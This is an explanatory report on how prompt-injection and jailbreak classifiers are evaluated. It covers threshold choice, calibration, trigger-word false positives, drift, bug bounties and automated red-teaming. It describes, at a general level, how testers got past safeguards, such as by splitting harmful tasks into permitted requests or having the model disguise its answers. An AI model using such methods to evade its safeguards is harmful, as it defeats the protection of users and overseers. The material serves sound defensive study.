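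Classifiers that read images together with text have the same problem. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on one benchmark produced average rates of 16% to 20% on another. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) applied thresholds from each of two benchmarks to the other. A 5% target became 1.7% to 13.6% in one direction and 55.0% to 79.5% in the other.

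The same paper separates two causes of failure on new data. One is a badly placed threshold, which the operator can fix by moving it, because the classifier still ranks attacks above harmless texts. The other is that the classifier no longer ranks them reliably, which moving the threshold can't fix.

### Three classifiers at fixed thresholds

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three prompt injection classifiers: ProtectAI v2 and the 86M and 22M versions of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of the 399 harmless prompts in deepset, then kept it fixed for four other test sets. The thresholds were very low, at 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. Because 1% of 399 is only about four prompts, the true rate at which each classifier flags similar harmless prompts could be anywhere from roughly 0.3% to 2.5%.

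Two of the other sets came from BIPIA, with an injected instruction at the end of an email or table. In 60 of these attacks, the instruction inserts a scam or misinformation. In the other 150, it hijacks the answer without adding harmful content, for example by changing its language. A third set contained 396 jailbreaks, and the fourth, NotInject, contains only harmless prompts. Each cell below gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of harmless texts flagged:

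| Test set | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% |
| BIPIA, harmful content | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% |
| BIPIA, hijacked answer | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% |
| NotInject | no attacks / 46.0% | no attacks / 19.2% | no attacks / 13.0% |

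Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, partly because the classifiers differ, but the 86M version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 by itself ranged from 1.0% to 69.3%. Even on deepset alone, all three classifiers missed more than half of the attacks. The hosting company Groq lists the 86M model as catching 97.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. With the threshold set for the same false-positive rate, Biswas found that it caught 46.8% of deepset's attacks.

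The BIPIA figures are less certain because the attack samples are small. The 21.7% miss rate represents 13 of 60 attacks, with a 95% interval of 12% to 33%. The 150 hijacks cover only five kinds of instruction, so they amount to fewer than 150 independent tests. Some of these hijacks may be outside what Prompt Guard 2 is meant to catch. Meta advertises it for both injections and jailbreaks, but it is designed to detect explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, and a request to reply in another language may not include such an attempt.

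ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of BIPIA's harmless documents but only 30.7% of the hijacked ones. Its AUC on the hijacks was 0.424, worse than guessing. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of BIPIA's own harmless documents, ProtectAI v2 missed 99.3% of the hijacks and Prompt Guard 2 86M missed 96.0%. Both classifiers had therefore looked better at detecting these attacks with the deepset thresholds than they did at a 1% false-positive rate.

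Biswas also tested a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, which missed 80.5% of the hijacks even though its AUC on them was 0.909. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so its threshold was stricter than intended. Biswas attributes the misses to the threshold alone, but doesn't report how many hijacks the model would catch if it flagged 1% of harmless documents. As the example of A and B shows, that number can't be inferred from a high AUC.

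### How confident the classifiers were when they missed

An operator might hope to catch missed attacks by sending borderline scores to a human reviewer. Biswas tested whether the misses were borderline with a measure called severity. If p is the score that a classifier gives a text,

severity = average of (1 − p) over all missed attacks.

A severity near 1 means the classifier scored its missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were at least ten misses to average. However, the low thresholds nearly guarantee this result. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so severity can't be lower than 1 minus the threshold, which is 0.996 for Prompt Guard 2 86M.

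Biswas acknowledges the floor and adds that the missed attacks scored about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, well below most of the thresholds. A reviewer who saw only scores near 0.5 would see none of these misses. But severity can't show that one classifier is more overconfident than another when both have such low thresholds.

The usual measure of whether scores deserve trust is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts texts into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of texts in it that are attacks:

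calibration error = sum over bins of (texts in bin / all texts) × |average score − share of attacks|.

For Prompt Guard 2 86M on BIPIA's harmful content, this error was 0.062, which looks good. Biswas then calculated it on the attacks alone, where every score should ideally be 1, and got 0.907, so the attacks' average score was only 0.093.

The overall calibration error is low because the test set contains 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A classifier that scored all 838 texts 0 would miss every attack, yet its error would be only 60/838, or 0.072. If the same 60 attacks were among 60,000 texts, the error would be 0.001. The rarer attacks are, the less they affect the overall error.

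A high error on attacks alone mainly shows that the classifier fails to recognise attacks, which the overall calibration error can hide. It doesn't prove that the scores are miscalibrated in the ordinary sense. A classifier that gave every text in this set a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated, because 7.2% of the texts are attacks, but its error on the attacks alone would be 0.928.

### Harmful wording and injected instructions

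To find out why the classifiers missed injections, Biswas varied two things separately. The instruction was either harmful or harmless in its wording, and it appeared either alone or inside a document. These are the average scores:

| Instruction | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless wording, alone | 0.523 | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| Harmless wording, in a document | 0.070 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
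| Harmful wording, alone | 0.226 | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| Harmful wording, in a document | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.012 |

A classifier that recognised injections should give an instruction a higher score when it appears inside a document, where it doesn't belong. None of the three classifiers scored it meaningfully higher there. Biswas concludes that they react to harmful content and not to whether an instruction has been inserted.

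That conclusion fits the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2, whose scores depended mainly on the wording, but not ProtectAI v2, which scored standalone instructions higher when their wording was harmless. A further test suggests that ProtectAI v2 reacts to the surrounding text. Biswas placed the same harmless-worded instructions in 600 characters of either ordinary prose or meaningless padding. The average score was 0.007 in the prose and 0.600 in the padding, so added length can't explain the low scores in documents.

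### Harmless texts with attack-like words

If a classifier relies on surface cues, it should also flag harmless texts that contain them. Li and Liu built NotInject to test this. They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and a set of ordinary prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise filtered the list, leaving 113 words such as "ignore". GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, a third of them with one of these words, a third with two and a third with three. Li and Liu checked the prompts by hand.

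They compared false positives on NotInject with those on ordinary harmless texts:

| System | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| PIGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

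The first Prompt Guard scored best on the attacks, but it flagged almost everything else too. ProtectAI v2 is the clearest case of reliance on particular words, because it flagged NotInject prompts about three times as often as ordinary ones. When a user asked whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code, ProtectAI v2 put most of its attention on "ignore" and classified the question as an injection. A low NotInject rate isn't enough to show that a classifier works, since one that flags nothing would have a rate of zero. Llama Guard 3 came close to that rate but missed most of the attacks.

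*PromptShield* (2025) also evaluated the first Prompt Guard and found nearly the opposite. At the default threshold, the classifier flagged 2.9% of harmless texts and caught 22.8% of attacks. At a stricter threshold, set to allow at most 1% false positives, it caught 12.8%, whereas Meta had reported 71% at that rate. *PromptShield* counted only "injection" verdicts, although the classifier can also label a text "jailbreak". If Li and Liu counted both, that would explain part of the difference.

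Newer classifiers seem to flag fewer harmless prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the NotInject prompts with one attack-like word and 3.5% of those with three. IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 2 of the 113 prompts with one such word (1.8%) and 12 of the 113 with three (10.6%). Some vendors are still working on the problem, and Lapine's 2026 release notes for CrowdStrike's malicious-prompt detector list fewer false positives on harmless prompts with words such as "ignore".

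Li and Liu also tried to stop PIGuard from relying on particular words. They ran each token in its vocabulary through it separately. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged was one it had wrongly learned to treat as a sign of an attack. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, and the researchers retrained PIGuard with these texts included. The share of NotInject prompts it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while detection rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. But GPT-4o-mini had also written NotInject in much the same way, so some of the improvement may come from the training texts being similar to the test.

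### Harmless prompts about security

Shire and Kim tested whether this kind of training helps with harmless texts from other sources. PIDS-Bench includes 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks and 872 from public collections of chats and instructions. They selected the 872 by subject, such as security or system prompts, without checking how any classifier scored them. A second person relabelled a sample of 200 prompts from the combined set and disagreed with the first labeller on whether a prompt was harmless in only one case.

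Shire and Kim's best classifier had an F1 of 98.8% on an ordinary test set and flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in it. It flagged 31.4% of the collected security prompts and 48.1% of the written ones. They then added 419 harmless examples in the style of the written prompts to the training data. After that, the classifier flagged only 0.1% of the written prompts but still flagged 31.0% of the collected ones, so testing only on the written prompts would have made the problem look solved. A second classifier's rate on the collected prompts fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, a change that could be due to chance.

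Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds for three classifiers, each trained five times, and no setting kept F1 at 95% or more while flagging at most 10% of the collected prompts. For the best classifier, the lowest flagging rate that met the F1 requirement averaged 22.6%. In one of its training runs, 32% of all the harmless security prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so they were far from borderline.

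Surface cues probably explain many of these errors. The classifier flagged 59.1% of collected prompts with instruction-like phrasing, such as a request to play a role, and 24.7% of the others. A crude keyword filter that caught only 3.5% of the ordinary attacks flagged 22.9% of the harmless security prompts. Rates also varied between everyday subjects, and a simple classifier based on word counts flagged none of 250 medical texts but 25.2% of 250 legal ones. The 31.4% figure could therefore matter to a company whose users often write about security, but it is not an estimate for ordinary traffic.

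### One threshold for sixteen datasets

Some evaluators choose a different threshold for each dataset, which an operator can't do for traffic with unknown labels. In *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (Constellation Network, 2026), Goehausen and Sousa report using one threshold for all 16 datasets to evaluate Gate AI, which their employer sells.

Gate AI caught 95.4% of the attacks at the chosen threshold, which had the highest F1 among those that flagged no more than 1% of the pooled harmless texts. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 98.9% of the attacks and flagged 4.2% of the harmless texts.

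The single threshold suited some datasets better than others. Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset raised F1 from 80.2% to 91.9% on BIPIA, from 74.6% to 83.6% on ilion-bench, and from 90.8% to 91.7% on deepset. These gains aren't typical, because Goehausen and Sousa mostly show a retuned score only where it improved the result. They also picked the retuned thresholds using the test texts, which they acknowledge slightly inflates the scores.

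Using a single threshold is sound practice, but the overall F1 of 97.4% is less impressive than it looks. Most of the texts are attacks, so a system that flagged everything would have an F1 of 84.4%. On NotInject, Gate AI flagged 2.7% of the prompts, while Lakera Guard flagged 12.4% in Li and Liu's earlier test. That comparison may not be fair, because training on other NotInject prompts probably helped Gate AI. When the engineers held each dataset out of training, Gate AI's overall F1 fell to 94.6%.

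### What a score report needs

A report should explain how the evaluators chose the threshold, because the number alone means little. Across Shire and Kim's five training runs of the same classifier, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, yet F1 hardly changed. The report should also say whether the evaluators fixed the threshold before testing. *Passing the Test You Trained On* acknowledges that choosing a 1% threshold on the same harmless texts used for testing favours the classifiers.

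When a general-purpose model answers only yes or no, the wording of the prompt can have the same effect as a threshold, so any report of the results should include the exact prompt. Fomin tried four wordings with one model. The lowest detection rate for indirect injections was 11%, with 1.4% false positives, and the highest was 93%, with 18.9% false positives.

Readers also need to know where the harmless texts came from, how many there were and what share the classifier flagged. Meeting a target rate doesn't by itself show that a classifier is good. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) points out that any scoring method will flag close to the intended 5% of harmless texts if the calibration and test texts come from the same source. The paper compared methods for reusing a classifier built for one language model on another, and at that rate they caught between 6.2% and 81.1% of unsafe prompts.

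*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detection at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, so readers can use the rate closest to what they can tolerate. Separate figures for each kind of attack would also reveal gaps like MTK's. For example, a bank's evaluators might report that they set the threshold to flag 1% of 5,000 customer messages, and that the classifier then flagged 1.4% of the next 5,000. At that threshold, it might catch 80% of direct injections and 35% of those hidden in documents. The bank could then estimate its daily false alarms and see that it needs another defence for documents.

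## Whether scores hold up as attackers change

A detection rate measures how often a classifier catches existing attacks. Later attacks may differ for two reasons. One is drift, in which attacks change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Templates go in and out of fashion on forums, and when developers train their chat models to resist a popular template, users look for another. The other is adaptation, in which attackers respond to the classifier itself and change an attack until it gets through.

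If P_t is the population of attacks at time t, and f(x) is 1 when the classifier flags attack x and 0 when it doesn't, then

detection at time t = average of f(x) over attacks x drawn from P_t.

Attacks can change for reasons unrelated to the classifier (drift) or in response to it (adaptation). Researchers can measure the effect of drift by collecting dated attacks and scoring the classifier on each month's attacks. To measure the effect of adaptation, someone has to attack the classifier itself, because a different classifier would have provoked different attacks.

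### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* measures drift with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. The harmless queries come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers confirmed them by hand.

The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated. JailbreakChat was a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them, and the Internet Archive holds dated copies of it. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random. Half the time they favoured templates with the most votes, as a novice might, and half the time they favoured those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. They then added a different harmful request to each template.

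The researchers used the first month of data to train a classifier based on a small Llama model, then left it unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The rise is steep, but the loss is small compared with Fomin's held-out-source test, in which accuracy fell by 16 to 25 points on four sources.

The simulation may understate drift. All 3,000 simulated jailbreaks come from 76 templates, so the classifier repeatedly received the same templates with new requests attached. Much of the change in the dataset comes from known templates becoming more or less popular.

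### Retraining a classifier on its own labels

An operator could counter drift by having people label each week's traffic and retraining the classifier on it, but labelling all of it would be far too expensive. The researchers tried a cheaper method called self-training, in which the current classifier labelled each week's new prompts. They added those prompts to the training data as if every label were correct, with nobody checking labels after the first month, and then trained the next version.

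At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged classifier missed about 4% of attacks over the whole period, and weekly self-training cut that to 0.3%. Weekly retraining on correct labels also gave 0.3%, so human labelling would have added no measurable benefit. The 4% figure is uncertain by about two percentage points, but even the low end is well above 0.3%.

Self-training works only if the old classifier already detects most of the new attacks. Suppose attackers start using a variant of a known template. If the classifier catches 95% of the examples, those enter the training data labelled as attacks, and the next version learns to detect the variant. If it catches only 10%, the other 90% enter labelled as harmless, and retraining teaches the classifier to let the variant through.

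The experiments show that self-training can easily fail. When the first classifier had only one week of correctly labelled data, weekly self-training left a miss rate of 2.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% for retraining on correct labels. With monthly retraining, the self-trained classifier missed 4.4%, nearly the same as the 4.5% missed by a classifier that was never updated. When only the classifier's last layer was retrained, self-training raised the miss rate from 3.6% to 4.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

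The researchers also tested the self-trained classifier on prompts from two automated attack methods that were absent from the dataset. It caught 12% of the prompts from GCG, the search for nonsensical strings, and 9% of those from a method called AutoDAN. Even the regularly updated classifier therefore missed about nine in ten prompts from a new kind of attack, whereas nine months of drift had lowered the unchanged classifier's score by about five points.

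For such cases, the researchers built a second detector, active monitoring, which judges a prompt by its effect rather than its wording. When a prompt draws a harmful reply, the system removes the request from it, inserts ten other harmful requests in turn, and checks whether the model answers them. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, it classifies the prompt as a reusable jailbreak. Active monitoring caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts, and its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months. But it works only after the model has given a harmful reply, so it is mainly useful for alerting analysts to new techniques, which they can then add to the classifier's training data.

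None of this measures how attackers adapt to a classifier, because the researchers assume that attackers don't know about it or don't try to get around it. They also leave out attacks spread over several messages. The data are three years old, from 2023, when a typical jailbreak was a template copied from a website. Attackers can now ask a language model for new wordings, so the 5.5% is a poor guide to how fast a classifier trained today would get worse.

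### Measuring effort instead of catches

Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences with strong results on fixed attack sets often failed against adaptive attackers. Even if a persistent attacker will probably succeed eventually, a developer can still measure how much work that takes.

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested a classifier meant to stop a story-writing model from describing injuries (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, 2022). The researchers timed contractors as they looked for texts that the classifier wrongly passed. Training the classifier on earlier attacks roughly doubled the average time per success, from 20 to 44 minutes for contractors working unaided and from 13 to 26 minutes for those using a software tool. The classifier's performance on ordinary test data hardly changed, so a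 test on that data alone would have missed the improvement.

A search that finds no successful attacks also gives some evidence of how often testers would succeed. If they find successful attacks at a constant rate, the rule of three applies to hours of searching as it does to numbers of attacks. After 3,000 hours without a success, a developer could be 95% confident that similar testers would succeed less than once per 1,000 hours on average. In practice, the rate isn't constant, because people learn as they go and share what they find. A hundred people searching for ten hours each may also find fewer attacks than ten people searching for a hundred hours each.

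### The Constitutional Classifiers bounty

Sharma and colleagues used attacker effort as their main evidence in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and had language models generate examples from it to train the classifiers. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the reply as the model wrote it and could stop it partway.

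They then offered bounties through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 took an active part. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions the model answered. For most of the programme, participants could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

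Sharma and colleagues had a model without safety training answer each question, then turned the key points of its answers into a scoring guide. A language model scored the participants' answers against the guide. An answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the unrestricted model's answers. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no single report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

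They used usage logs, calibrated against participants' own accounts of their hours, to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that relying on self-reported hours may have made the estimate too high. By the rule of three, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak suggest a rate below one per 1,570 hours for this group of people. At the low end of the interval, the limit would be one per 1,080 hours.

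One report did seem to succeed on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced this apparent success to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. They didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers, but a real attacker would still have benefited. A benchmark that tests the classifier alone could not have revealed the error.

The scoring also overrated some answers. Many of the highest-scoring reports used milder versions of the question or contained replies so long that they gained points through sheer volume. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers would have helped an attacker much less than their scores suggest.

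### The deployable version faced a fixed test set

The classifiers in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company couldn't have deployed them. Sharma and colleagues built a version that needed less compute and raised far fewer false alarms. They tested it on synthetic jailbreaks, which combined ten questions about chemical weapons with many ways of disguising them. The main test used 5,681 attempts with techniques that weren't in the training data. The new classifiers cut the success rate from 86%, with only the model's own safety training, to under 5%, and refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

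The strongest evidence from human attackers therefore comes from tests of a classifier that was too strict to use. The evidence for the usable classifier comes from a fixed dataset of 5,681 attempts, which are all based on just ten requests and so count as far fewer independent attempts.

Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this gap by replaying a random tenth of the bounty prompts against other systems. About 14% succeeded against the safety-trained model alone and 0.5% against the bounty classifiers. Even fewer succeeded against an improved version covering the same subject matter, which refused about 1.7% of real traffic. But nobody in the bounty had attacked that version, and Sharma and colleagues caution that the result may not be representative.

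Only about 16% of the replayed prompts succeeded even against a model with no safety training. Participants had probably toned down their questions to get past the classifiers and ended up asking for little. The replayed prompts therefore share the weakness of other attacks tuned to an earlier target.

### A successor with fewer recorded breaks

Later testers got past the original design by splitting up harmful requests or having the model disguise its answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. To save money, they then added a cheaper classifier that screens exchanges first and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the production version, this first stage is a probe that reads the protected model's activations.

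They tested each system with a bounty, this time with eight questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got more than five of them answered in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.07% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.04% |
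| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.04% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.05% |

The evidence that the production version improved on the original is encouraging but weak. Its rate is about a quarter of the original's, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the two systems had been equally easy to break, and the 14 discoveries had fallen at random among all the attempts, there would still have been a 15% chance that the production version had one or none. The attempts also came from different bounties, some with different questions and payments, which could explain the lower rate.

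Time to discovery ranks the systems less clearly. The production version's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours. The exchange classifier had a universal jailbreak, but finding it took 100 hours. Which system looks stronger depends on whether the evaluator measures breaks per attempt, hours before the first break, or the number of questions a break unlocks.

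Experts outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty's participants had made 569,000 attempts without finding a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. They were a sample of attackers that did not include the strongest.

### What fixed benchmarks still do better

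People who favour fixed benchmarks can fairly reply that human testing is expensive, as Nasr and colleagues concede. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 in bounties to test one system. At that price, testing the 33 systems in BELLS-O would have cost more than $3 million in payments alone, and the testing would have to be repeated with every update.

The results would also be hard to compare, because they depend on who took part, what they earned, what feedback they got and what counted as success. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, its report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a public bounty with about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours to get past the model's cybersecurity classifiers, or close copies of them on another model. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, both on simpler tasks.

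Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a longer attack, but couldn't reliably get it to finish one. The institute's testers and the bounty participants had different goals and different means, so their times can't be compared directly. Bounty participants had no direct programming access to the model and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, while the institute combined manual and automated methods with help from cybersecurity experts. The institute warned that its times don't measure how robust the safeguards are relative to others.

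Bounty participants are a sample, just as crowd workers are. Sharma and colleagues selected participants for the first Constitutional Classifiers bounty partly for their ethical judgement, which is sensible but excludes the people the classifiers are meant to stop. Fixed datasets have the same weakness, but every classifier is at least tested on the same attacks.

### Automated attackers can narrow their search

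Automated attackers are cheaper, and a developer can run the same one against every system. But an attacker trained only to succeed may keep repeating the attacks that work. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a language model to attack a smaller chat model, rewarded it only for success, and periodically retrained the target to refuse the attacks that had worked.

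To measure variety, Tava used a program that represents each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each of 26 harmful requests, the attacker wrote eight attacks, and Tava measured the distance between every pair:

diversity retention = average distance for the trained attacker / average distance for the untrained attacker.

A value of 1 means that training left the variety unchanged. Three separate runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, so variety fell by 37% to 39%. Over the same training, the success rate of the first attack on each request, measured against the original target, rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. Attacks that present the request as fiction or a hypothetical made up 14% of successes early in training and 63% near the end.

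Part of the measured loss came from length, because the trained attacker wrote longer texts, and longer texts lie closer together on this measure whatever they contain. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%. The narrowing also varied between runs. In one run, a single family of attacks supplied 79% of the final successes, while in another, four families supplied most of them.

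The study is small, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which can exaggerate an effect. The target was a chat model, not a separate safety classifier. Nobody checked by hand how many different ideas the attacks contained. Even so, the results suggest that success rates should be reported with some measure of how varied the attacks are. If a developer blocks the approach an automated attacker uses most and the attacker's success rate falls, the classifier may still be open to approaches the attacker has stopped trying.

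### What Anthropic reports about its deployed classifiers

Anthropic's recent system cards report several kinds of evidence. For Fable 5, besides the bounty and the outside testing, Anthropic ran an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and go back whenever the classifiers blocked it. It completed 5% of a set of cyberattack tasks on Fable 5, compared with 73% on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, two earlier models with their usual safeguards. Anthropic also said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which is a claim about effort, not a detection rate.

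Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 12 June the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure measures detection of one known technique, and future attackers will presumably try others.

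Anthropic also disputed that the bypass was serious, because weaker public models could do everything it had unlocked. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for such disputes, noting that the industry had no agreed one. It rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 based on how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how easily attackers can turn them into an attack, and how easily attackers can find them. A jailbreak's rating can therefore change even if the classifier doesn't. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find a certain software flaw might be serious while no other tool can find that flaw, but it rates 0 once every scanner can.

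Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports coverage and robustness separately. Coverage is the share of a fixed set of harmful cybersecurity examples that the classifiers flag. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of that measure, so the set can no longer show improvement, though it could still show a decline. To test robustness, Anthropic used a revised version of its automated attacker and found Fable 5.1 about as resistant as Fable 5. Because it had changed some of the tasks, it reran the older models instead of reusing their published scores. Anthropic also used samples of real traffic to check how often the classifiers block defensive work. Fable 5.1 blocked less of it than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5, another recent model.

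Outside testers found a weakness that a higher detection rate or a lower threshold would not obviously fix. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. It never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without revealing the target or the overall aim. Four of those sessions ended in a working attack, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps each time. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable 5.1's help. In an attack dataset that labels each text separately, most of those requests would be labeled harmless, and the classifier would be scored as correct for letting them through.
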